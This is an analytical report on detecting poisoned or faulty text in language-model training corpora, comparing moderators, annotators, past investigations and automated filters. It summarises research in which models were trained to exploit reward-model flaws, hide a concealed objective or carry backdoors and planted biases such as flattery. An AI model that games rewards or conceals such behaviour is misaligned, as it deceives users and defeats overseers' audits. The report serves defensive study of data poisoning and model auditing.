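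The accuracy target would be useless for a corpus. In the example corpus, a reviewer who approved every document without opening it would be right 39,999,999 times out of 40 million. A developer would have to measure the detection rate separately, using documents it knew to be poisoned.

### Error rates published by Meta

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has published more about its mistakes than most platforms. In 2018, according to VICE, Facebook aimed for an error rate below 1%. That November, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a note that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content (a copy is in the Dutch health ministry's published correspondence, Ministerie van VWS, 2020). He attributed most of the errors to fine distinctions in the rules, such as those between a real gun and a paintball gun, or between using a slur and condemning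 it.

This is the most direct figure for human moderators, but it combines two kinds of error. An error rate of 10% could mean that moderators left up many harmful posts, removed many harmless ones, or did some of both.

The news organisation ProPublica got a much higher figure. In 2017 it asked readers for posts they thought Facebook had judged wrongly, received more than 900, and asked the company about 49 of them. Most were posts that readers saw as hate speech and moderators had left up. NYU Stern reports that Facebook admitted a mistake in 22 cases, or 45%. But readers had submitted these posts because they disagreed with the decision, so 45% is far above the rate for ordinary posts.

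More recent figures cover only removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the third quarter of 2025, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). These percentages measure precision, so they don't show how many harmful posts stayed up. They also include posts that software removed without human involvement.

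Reviewers would not match Meta's high precision in a corpus, because poison would be far rarer there than rule-breaking posts are on Meta's platforms. According to the same report, wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of everything people posted. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% in the example corpus, precision would be only 0.0025%, even if reviewers found all the poison.

Meta's estimates of how much harmful content there is also depend on human judgement, because people label the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the estimated prevalence of nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and procedures. If so, the changes raised the estimate by about half without any change in what people posted. A developer who used a random sample to estimate how common a fault is in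 a corpus could see a similar jump after retraining its reviewers, and the margin of sampling error would not account for it.

### Appeals in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms the right to challenge moderation decisions. Users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

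This does not mean that moderators are wrong 30% of the time. Software made many of the original decisions, and people are more likely to appeal a decision if it was wrong. Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong, r the share of appeals that succeed, and k how many times likelier users are to appeal a wrong decision than a correct one. If platforms settle every appeal correctly, then:

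e ÷ (1 − e) = (1 ÷ k) × r ÷ (1 − r)

When 30% of appealed decisions are reversed, the error rate across all decisions is also 30% only if users appeal right and wrong decisions equally often. If they are five times as likely to appeal a wrong decision, the error rate is about 8%, and if they are 20 times as likely, it is about 2%. Nobody has published how much likelier users are to appeal wrong decisions, so the Commission's figure could fit almost any error rate up to 30%.

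Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, reviews disputes over platforms' moderation decisions. In the year to March 2026, it examined 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and disagreed with 1,006, or 70%, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The share ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok. For posts reported as misinformation, the centre disagreed with only 96 of 310 decisions, or 31%.

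The selection effect is even stronger here. Three groups that campaign against hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes the centre reviewed about content left online. One, the Slovak group digiQ, mostly sent posts that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed, so the 70% partly reflects posts that no moderator had read.

Some published rates are higher still because platforms failed to supply the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe decided 7,378 cases in the user's favour for this reason, without seeing the post. Adding them to the cases it did review would raise its overall rate from 59% to 88%. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* a rate of 84% for User Rights, a similar body in Berlin where two of them work. The rate was 72% in cases that involved a full legal review.

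The European data are therefore of little use for estimating how often moderators make mistakes, but they are better evidence that written rules leave room for disagreement. When a platform's staff had assessed a post, the centre's experts applied the same policy to the same text and often reached the opposite conclusion.

### How far AI has replaced moderators

Platforms are now moving much of this work to AI. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would rely less on outside moderation companies over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that have supplied moderators. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News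 International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review of certain types of content by the end of the year.

TikTok is making a similar change. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs at the two companies in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, and that the companies were also moving some of the work elsewhere. In November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) described TikTok's approach as "AI-first moderation".

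Meta says it uses AI to enforce its content rules because AI makes fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and uses it only when it consistently does better than existing methods. People still write the rules, check the systems and make the most serious decisions, such as whether to restore a disabled account. Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, as reported in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026).

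These comparisons are also rare evidence of how much moderators miss. If AI found 10% more violations than people in the same set of posts, then people found at most 91% of them. For adult sexual solicitation, Meta reports that AI caught twice as much as review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If both again checked the same posts, the teams caught at most half of the violations. Meta doesn't say whether the teams misjudged the posts they missed or never opened them.

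Some Meta employees disagree that the change has improved moderation. They told the Guardian that the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that break no rules. Some moderation teams had lost half their staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) also reports that the group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That count depends on how many cases people report to the group, and some takedowns may have been correct. AI could also be more accurate on average but worse in some languages.

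The same conclusion may not hold for a pretraining corpus. Meta can train and test its systems on years of moderators' decisions, and VICE reports that the company was already training many of its tools on them in 2018. Developers have far fewer confirmed examples of poisoned web pages. But if platforms find that AI matches their staff at applying written rules, paying people to look for known signs of poisoning would be hard to justify.

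### Errors and disagreement among annotators

Annotators usually work from clear instructions, and many of their tasks are simple, but their labels still contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. They used software to flag suspicious labels and asked five crowd workers, who are paid for small online tasks, to check each one. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The average error rate was at least 3.3% across the datasets and about 6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by crowd workers. The true rates could be higher, since nobody checked the labels the software hadn't flagged.

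Researchers had used most of these datasets for years without noticing or correcting thousands of wrong labels, even though anyone who looked at a mislabeled example could see the mistake.

Annotators often disagree when a task requires judgement. In *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), at least ten crowd workers judged each of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages for personal attacks. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.45. That is in the same range as the results for propaganda, although personal attacks seem easier to recognise than attempts to manipulate.

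Developers often resolve disagreements between reviewers by majority vote, which removes occasional mistakes. With poisoned documents, a majority vote could discard the one correct answer, as when only one reviewer in three notices that a drug dose is wrong. Sending a specialist every document that any reviewer flags would avoid this, but the specialist would also receive every reviewer's false alarms.

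### Fatigue

Evidence on whether annotators get worse over time is limited, and the largest study found no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) analysed nine million annotations by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Some of the workers had repeated the same task for weeks or months. The quality of each worker's output stayed very stable, and the researchers could predict it from the worker's first five tasks, so a developer could use a short trial to choose reviewers.

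But workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own hours and can stop when they are tired, while moderators can't, and some work nine or ten hours a day, according to Steiger and colleagues. The Mechanical Turk study also mainly concerned labelling pictures, where every item needs an answer, whereas a corpus reviewer would almost always give the same answer. The decline in attention found in laboratory studies of long watches may therefore still apply. Meta's published error figures don't show whether it does, because they aren't broken down by hour of the shift.

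Stress could also lower accuracy over time by wearing reviewers down or causing experienced ones to leave. Steiger and colleagues describe burnout among moderators and report that constant accuracy checks can be as stressful as quotas. In 2021 they knew of no scientific study of how common post-traumatic stress disorder was among moderators, let alone of its effect on their decisions. Reviewers of a pretraining corpus would see no violent videos, and they would see less disturbing text if safety filters had already run, so they might stay longer.

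### Annotators who use AI

Developers who pay for human judgement may get a language model's output instead. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to summarise a text, gave them no instructions about AI, and estimated that around 30% used a language model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. Summaries written with AI were good but more similar to each other.

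As language models have improved, the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated participants have become less reliable. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

An AI-text detector can test written summaries, but it has nothing to test when a reviewer only clicks "keep" or "flag". If the reviewer let a model decide, the decisions might be more accurate than the reviewer's own, but the developer would be paying human wages for the output of an automated filter. Several reviewers who used the same model would also tend to miss the same documents, so a second opinion would add little. A developer could prevent reviewers from using models by having them work in an office on computers without internet access, but this would raise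 the cost and stop them from checking facts.

### How reviewing a corpus differs from moderation

According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, moderators usually review posts that software or other users have already flagged as possible violations. Violations are therefore much more common in a moderator's queue than on the platform as a whole. Someone reading an unfiltered corpus would have no such flags, and because people miss more targets when targets are rare, they would miss a larger share than moderators do.

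Moderators also know what they are looking for. Facebook designed its rules as a series of yes-or-no questions so that reviewers in California and Dublin would reach the same answer, and its teams still got more than one case in ten wrong. A developer could write similar questions for known signs of poison, such as long runs of random characters. Reviewers would probably apply these more accurately than rules about hate speech, but they would tend to miss any form of poison the questions didn't cover.

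For false claims, fact-checkers are a better comparison. In 2020, Facebook sent suspicious posts to more than 60 fact-checking organisations, most of which assigned only a handful of reporters to the work. NYU Stern found that there were far more potentially false posts than the organisations could check. A corpus reviewer with a moderator's quota would have no time to check anything, so the miss rate for well-written falsehoods would be much higher than moderation error rates.

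Other differences would make the corpus reviewer's work easier. Facebook tried to review every reported post within 24 hours, while a developer can wait weeks. The moderators in India judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East, but a developer could give each reviewer documents about places they know, in a language they know well. The extra time and familiar material should reduce misses and false alarms.

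False alarms also do much less harm in corpus review than in content moderation. A developer who wrongly drops a web page loses one document out of 10 billion, and its author will probably never know, whereas a platform that wrongly removes a post silences someone who may complain or take the case to a dispute body. Corpus reviewers could therefore lower the miss rate by flagging anything that seemed slightly odd, since dropping 1% of the example corpus by mistake would still leave 9.9 billion documents.

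Platforms learn from complaints where their moderators go wrong. Users' appeals led to the reversal of almost 50 million decisions in Europe, and campaign groups searched for hate speech that platforms had missed. Nobody outside the developer can check a private corpus this way. Reviewers who kept missing the same kind of poisoned document would have no reason to change how they worked until a model trained on those documents misbehaved.

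## How planted and faulty text in training data has been traced

Researchers have found planted or faulty text in several real collections of training data. Only one of the discoveries described here came from reading random samples. In the other cases, people already had something to look for, such as a list of websites or an odd phrase.

### Random samples in many languages

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) checked five public collections of web text, each divided into corpora by language or language pair. The study drew 100 random lines from each of 205 corpora and recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages well. Lines ranged from a single word to a short paragraph. One volunteer judged each line and marked it if it was in the wrong language, was not language at all or, in collections of translated sentences, was mistranslated.

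Fifteen of the 205 samples contained no usable text, and in 87 less than half the text was usable. Much of the text labelled as Shona, a language of Zimbabwe, was Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda. A corpus of Japanese in Latin letters contained Spanish, French and English. In a collection meant to pair sentences with their translations, an English sentence about Boris Johnson being prime minister of the UK was matched with a Dutch one about Mark Rutte being prime minister of the Netherlands. These errors occurred because software had misidentified languages or matched the wrong sentences, not because anyone had planted them.

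Small samples were enough because the faults were so common. If half the lines in a corpus are unusable, someone who reads ten has about one chance in 1,000 of seeing nothing wrong. A native speaker checked 100 well-formed English sentences in less than two minutes. Volunteers who didn't know a language used dictionaries and web searches, and took up to two hours per sample. In one collection of translations, such volunteers agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a line was correct.

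If one in every 40 million lines had been poisoned, the volunteers would have had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of seeing a poisoned line among the roughly 21,000 they read.

Even these very common faults had mostly gone unreported. OSCAR, one of the collections, had been public since 2019, about two years before the audit. Kreutzer and colleagues explain that developers had mainly tested the data in widely used languages, where its quality was good. A random line from mC4, another of the collections, has a 63% chance of being in one of its eight largest languages, all of which were nearly faultless. The audit found the problems because it sampled each language separately.

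Developers could repeat this check on current corpora with little labor. Checking 100 lines in each of 1,000 languages, roughly the number in FineWeb-2, would take 33 to 2,000 hours at the volunteers' speeds. Developers could also sample each large website the same way. These samples would expose any language or site that consisted mostly of junk.

### Looking up known propaganda sites

The Pravda network is a group of hundreds of websites that spread pro-Russian material. According to ISD, which researches disinformation, the sites mainly republish Telegram posts, along with articles from Russian state media. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and the Finnish company CheckFirst have counted more than 3.7 million articles from the network. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) dates the network's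 activity to 2014 and reports that it has targeted more than 80 countries and regions, relying heavily on machine translation.

Investigators already had a list of the network's sites, so they could look for its text in training data without reading a corpus. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, which held about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

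If all 40,000 were in the example corpus, they would make up one document in 250,000. Someone reading documents at random would need about five years of work to have a 50% chance of finding one. The reader would also have to recognise it as part of a coordinated campaign, even though much of the text is copied or translated news. By contrast, a search by web address finds every page from a listed site, regardless of topic.

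DFRLab also tried to test whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that had not been through post-training, had learned such text. The investigators gave the model the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued with the rest. They couldn't properly test Pravda articles this way, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of them.

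The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. RT published the article in January 2023, and Common Crawl saved it at least 17 times that year. The close match is good evidence that the model trained on the text, though copies on other websites could also have contributed. It doesn't show that the model would repeat the false story when someone asked about Ukraine.

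The investigators could not get the model to reproduce any content from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. Common Crawl also listed many pages from Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, but the saved copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. The model still reproduced one of the network's press releases, about a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

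The evidence on the Pravda network shows that its pages are in an archive that developers use, but not how many pass the developers' filters or how they affect a finished model. DFRLab goes further, concluding that propaganda has already compromised training data and will almost certainly skew future models. Studies of chatbots don't settle the question, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat the network's claims or cite its links without having trained on its pages. ISD cites research in which leading models repeated the network's narratives up to 33% of the time. Its own study measured citations instead, and found that popular models rarely cited the network's links.

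In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi describes searching Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024 for the network. Brandizzi first searched web addresses for "pravda", the Russian word for truth, but soon decided that this was not comprehensive enough and compiled a list of 306 domains from other investigators' reports. The search would still have missed any site that those investigators had missed.

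Investigators found illegal images in LAION-5B, a dataset of links to captioned images, by matching its contents against a list of known illegal images. This spares people from looking at each picture, but it cannot find an illegal image that nobody has identified before.

### A nonsense phrase in scientific papers

In early 2025, scientists noticed a technical-sounding but meaningless phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", in published papers. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traced it to two papers from the 1950s that had been printed in columns. The software that digitised them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Gizmodo credits the website Retraction Watch with pointing to one of these papers, a 1959 article on bacterial cell walls, in February 2025.

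The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" reappeared decades later in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Witzenberger told Freethink that this difference showed roughly when the error had entered the training data. The researchers compared what they knew about each model's data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. They did not find the documents from which GPT-3 had learned the phrase.

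GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the phrase had been in training data for about five years before anyone traced it. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. Ordinary reviewers would probably have missed it, because recognising the mistake takes some knowledge of microscopy. Even Elsevier, a large scientific publisher, at first defended the term in one of its papers and later issued a correction.

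Once people know about an error like this, software can find every copy of the exact phrase. Some programs that screen scientific papers now do this, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that they catch only known errors. A filter that removed every page with the phrase would also remove articles explaining that it is nonsense, so a person might still have to read the matches.

### Campaigns that announce themselves

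Some people now openly try to poison AI training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to trick AI companies into crawling text that damages their models. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. It's unclear whether any of the text has reached a trained model or how easily filters could remove it. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing movement that similarly aims to make future models less reliable.

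The best-known successes in planting false text for AI systems involved live search instead of training. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about data poisoning that started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. Coordinated posts claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this as fact. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) covered the prank on 26 June, less than three weeks after the invented death. The posts almost certainly reached the summary through search results, since developers would hardly have had time to train a new model on them and release it.

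Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a similar story about a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page with an entirely made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite the title, the speed again suggests that the chatbots found the page through live search rather than learning it from training data.

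When false text reaches a chatbot through search, the company can change the answer by blocking the page. DuckDuckGo's summary now appears to be correct. Reviewers of a pretraining corpus face a different problem, because the effect of false text in training data would appear only after the developer had finished the model, when blocking the original page would no longer help. Neither prank shows that a few posts can change what a model learns in pretraining.

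A human reviewer who opened one of the rabies posts would have recognised the joke at once, though an AI summary presented it as fact. The post also claimed that Vice President JD Vance had died, giving his birth year as 2001 and his age as 205. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its content was clearly satire.

Open campaigns also give developers something to search for. One rule could exclude everything from a particular Reddit group, though it would miss copies of the posts on other websites. Someone trying to plant a backdoor unnoticed would have good reason to avoid creating a public group with 46,000 followers.

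### A rehearsal with planted documents

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) gives the most detailed account of people tracing planted documents. In a test at Anthropic, the researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers had a language model write documents about 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also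 trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

The planted documents imitated ordinary text, including company memos and summaries of scientific papers. In one, a food blogger discussed chocolate recipes and mentioned an invented Oxford University study of reward models.

Three of the teams received the model and samples of its training data. The samples included 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, 0.01% of which came from the planted documents. The fourth team could only question the model.

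| Team | Access | Hours from start to discovery | Total researcher-hours | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model and data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model and data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | At least 14, without success | At least 70 | No |

One researcher made Team 1's discovery using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features and shows which training passages activate each one most strongly. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the features that became active. After almost 200 of them, the researcher found one that responded to text about flaws in reward models. The passages that activated it came from the planted documents. The researcher,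 who was in New York, had finished before most of the team in California were awake, so the organisers split the team and let the others continue as Team 2.

Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to the end of an unrelated answer. It found a feature that was active when the model changed the subject like this, then examined similar features. One led to a few training conversations in which the organisers had accidentally left marks of the model's hidden reasoning. The team used these to get the model to reveal more odd behaviours, then combined the behaviours in one prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt led to the planted documents.

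Team 3 began the model's answers with words that implied the model had something to hide, then read hundreds of the continuations. These repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the training data for both, but first it searched for two names from a training conversation, "Carlos Mendoza" and "Jenna Wright". This search found a planted document that mentioned a different Carlos Mendoza. Marks and colleagues consider the match a lucky accident, since the language model that wrote the documents tended to reuse names. They believe the planned searches would have succeeded immediately.

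These are the shortest routes to the answer, but the teams also followed false leads. The model tended to insert atomic numbers into its answers because it had learned from the planted documents that reward models score such details highly. Some team members searched those numbers for coded messages.

### Why searching is faster than reading

None of the successful teams found the documents by reading the corpus at random. With one planted document in 10,000, a reader would need to read about 6,900 documents for an even chance of finding one. At 750 words each, that would take about 360 hours. In the hour and a half that Team 1 needed, the same reader would have read 29 documents and had a 0.3% chance of finding one.

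The researchers later tested simpler searches and judged each by how many results a person would have to read. If one result in seven was planted, a person could solve the puzzle quickly, but one in 500 would be too few. Keywords such as "AI model" worked, but an investigator might not have thought of them. Most combinations of words describing a particular mistake failed.

Searching by meaning worked better. Software converted the search phrase and each document into lists of numbers representing their content, then ranked the documents by how close they were to the phrase. With the sentence Team 1 had used, a planted document ranked 20th, and reading 20 documents takes about an hour. Searching with descriptions of the model's odd habits also often found planted documents, but searching with examples of those habits usually didn't. Team 1's result therefore didn't depend on access to the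 model's internals, although sparse autoencoders worked in some cases where this kind of search failed.

Nineteen clean sequences ranked above the first planted one, assuming the search covered all 4.5 million sequences. The example corpus is about 2,200 times as large, so by a rough calculation, about 42,000 clean documents might rank above the first planted one there. One person could read them in about 15 months, whereas random reading would take 810 person-years for an even chance of finding poison. A slightly better or worse search phrase could change the 15-month estimate enormously.

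The test was easier than a real investigation in several ways. The planted documents were rare, but 4,000 times as common as poisoned documents in the example corpus. They openly discussed the mistakes the model had learned to exploit, whereas the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues did not describe the behaviour they planted. The organisers had also packed the planted documents together, so finding one led to several others. Marks and colleagues think keyword searches are unlikely to be useful with real pretraining data.

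The teams also knew they were looking for a fault. Their instructions mentioned "concerning" behaviour, and the first researcher took the wording of the successful prompt from that phrase. A developer with no reason to suspect a model would probably not assign anyone to search, and wouldn't know what to search for. There were only four teams, of different sizes, so the hours in the table are a poor guide to how long another investigation would take.

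Outsiders investigating a commercial model are usually in the same position as the team without data. After at least 70 researcher-hours, that team had identified less than 15% of the related behaviours and had not found their cause. Marks and colleagues believe it could have succeeded in principle, because the model would describe the invented Oxford study to anyone who knew to ask about it.

### Starting from the model alone

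A later test gives a better idea of how often an investigator can find the initial clue. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent did the investigating, because human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat an investigation once they know the answer. The agent could question a model and use one additional tool, but it had no access to the training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any of them was right.

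The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only ask ordinary questions. It reliably found behaviours that appeared in everyday answers, such as flattery, but it rarely found the one in which the model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be even harder to find, because an investigator would have to guess the trigger.

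The best tool raised overall success to 58%. It gave the model many plain-text openings, without conversation formatting, and collected what the model wrote next. This worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with a success rate of up to 87%. Such a model tends to continue the text in the style of those documents. An investigator who also had the corpus could search it for phrases from the output, much as Team 3 planned to do with the Oxford study.

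On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger of two kinds of secrecy training, the agent succeeded in only 22% of runs on average, and almost no tool helped. The document-trained models may have been unusually easy cases, because each had learned from 40,000 documents about its behaviour in fine-tuning, which is much heavier exposure than 250 documents in a whole pretraining corpus.

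Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator agent, and it often failed even when it had good evidence. Summaries of test conversations showed one model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for a tendency to please the user. In other runs, it followed a misleading clue and stopped asking the simple questions that would have worked. People or newer models might reason better, but they would still have to work out what the documents mean, even if a tool found the right ones.

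### Cases nobody has found

The known cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others there are. They are also the easiest kinds to find. The faults in the language corpora were extremely common, the propaganda came from sites that investigators were already watching, and the Reddit group publicised its own work. None of the known cases was a backdoor planted in the pretraining data of a commercial model.

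The lack of a known backdoor is only weak evidence that there are none. If each attack independently has a probability d of being traced, the chance that m attacks all go untraced is (1 − d)^m. With d at 10%, that chance is 59% for five attacks and 12% for 20.

A backdoor might well go undiscovered, because users who don't enter its trigger would have nothing strange to report. It would also need less text than the Pravda network has left behind, since 250 documents are less than 1% of the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl.

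The record would also be missing recent cases that people may trace later. Investigators showed that a model had memorised the RT article more than three years after RT published it, and the microscopy phrase went untraced for about five years. If a poisoned document takes that long to trace, one that entered a corpus in 2025 might not be found until 2028 or 2030, and developers could have reused the corpus for several more models by then.

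## What automated filters catch and miss

Software can score every document in a corpus, which no affordable team of people could do. But developers designed most of today's filters to remove low-quality text, not text that someone planted deliberately.

### How filters decide

The simplest filters count features of the text, such as line lengths and repeated lines. *The FineWeb Datasets* describes three rules that drop a document if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation, at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The developers compared more than 50 such statistics in a better and a worse version of the same crawl, then trained small models to see which rules helped. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens. They would remove a page made up mostly of menus, but they don't test whether a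 page's statements are true or who wrote them.

Perplexity filters use a small language model to measure how predictable a text is. For a document of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

Here p is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a common version of the filter, which drops the documents whose scores are farthest from the median in either direction. Random characters usually score very high, and endlessly repeated phrases very low. The scores are less reliable for kinds of text the model never saw in training, so some noise passes as valid. A well-written false claim about a medicine would probably score like any other medical text, since each word follows naturally from the last.

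Outlier detectors flag documents that differ from the rest of the corpus. Seo and colleagues propose one that needs no language model. It calculates how often each token occurs in the corpus, then computes two numbers for each document: the average of the logarithms of its tokens' frequencies, and the standard deviation of the frequencies themselves. Ordinary prose mixes common words such as "the" with rarer ones in fairly steady proportions, so a document far from the median on either number is probably not prose. The most extreme documents were strings of line breaks, text in other languages and lists of nouns.

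This method flags documents for being rare. When the team added Chinese documents equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter classed nearly all of them as outliers. When the share was more than 20%, it flagged them about as often as chance would predict.

Quality classifiers learn from examples. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, the developers had Meta's Llama 3 score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores and kept the pages it scored at 3 or above, which cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A page that presents a false claim in the style of a textbook could score well.

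Developers can ask a language-model judge any question about a document, including whether a claim is correct, but its answers are more dependable for some questions than for others. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a dataset of 24 trillion tokens in which every document has labels for attributes such as subject, type of page and quality. The developers compared labels from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, with those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 on a page's broad subject but only 0.52 on whether its content was technically correct.

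A much smaller model that the developers trained for the task scored 0.72 on correctness, and the best models of late 2026 may do better. But two models can agree on a false claim, particularly if they learned it from the same web pages.

### What filtering costs

Scoring all of FineWeb for educational value took 6,000 GPU-hours on H100s, or 400 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-FineWeb*, used a simpler classifier based on short sequences of words, which runs on ordinary processors. They estimate that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes 1,000 hours on 80 of these processors. *FLUX* reports that the filtering stage takes about 300 processor-hours per terabyte of input in two widely used pipelines and 47 in its own. The table's conversions assume that a trillion tokens is about 4.5 terabytes of text.

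| Method | Time per trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Filtering stage, *FLUX* | 210 processor-hours |
| Filtering stage, FineWeb | 1,400 processor-hours |
| Word frequencies, Seo and colleagues | 1,600 processor-hours |
| Simple quality classifier, Wang and colleagues | 5,300 processor-hours |
| FineWeb-Edu quality classifier | 400 GPU-hours |
| Small labelling model, *Essential-Web v1.0* | 3,750 GPU-hours |
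| Perplexity, Seo and colleagues | 8,900 GPU-hours |
| 32-billion-parameter judge, *Essential-Web v1.0* | 195,000 GPU-hours |
| Human reading at 238 words a minute | 52.5 million person-hours |

The GPUs differ in speed, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The perplexity figure comes from slower GPUs than the others and excludes the 160 GPU-hours spent training the small model that did the scoring. Like the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the more elaborate outlier detectors convert each document into a list of numbers representing its content, so they would probably need at least as much compute as the classifier.

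Running the FineWeb-Edu classifier over the example corpus would take 4,000 GPU-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, that would cost $6,000 to $12,000, compared with $7.9 billion for human reading. One GPU would score about 130,000 documents in the time a person needs to read one.

A large judge needs much more compute. At the speed reported in *Essential-Web v1.0*, the 32-billion-parameter model would need almost 2 million GPU-hours for the example corpus, more than the 1.4 million estimated for one training pass over the same text. The model spends most of that time writing its answers, which averaged 791 tokens per document. It ran 4.5 times as fast with much shorter answers and no instructions to read. Checking the whole corpus for AI authorship with a leading commercial model would cost $270 million, but that is still only about a thirtieth of the cost of human reading.

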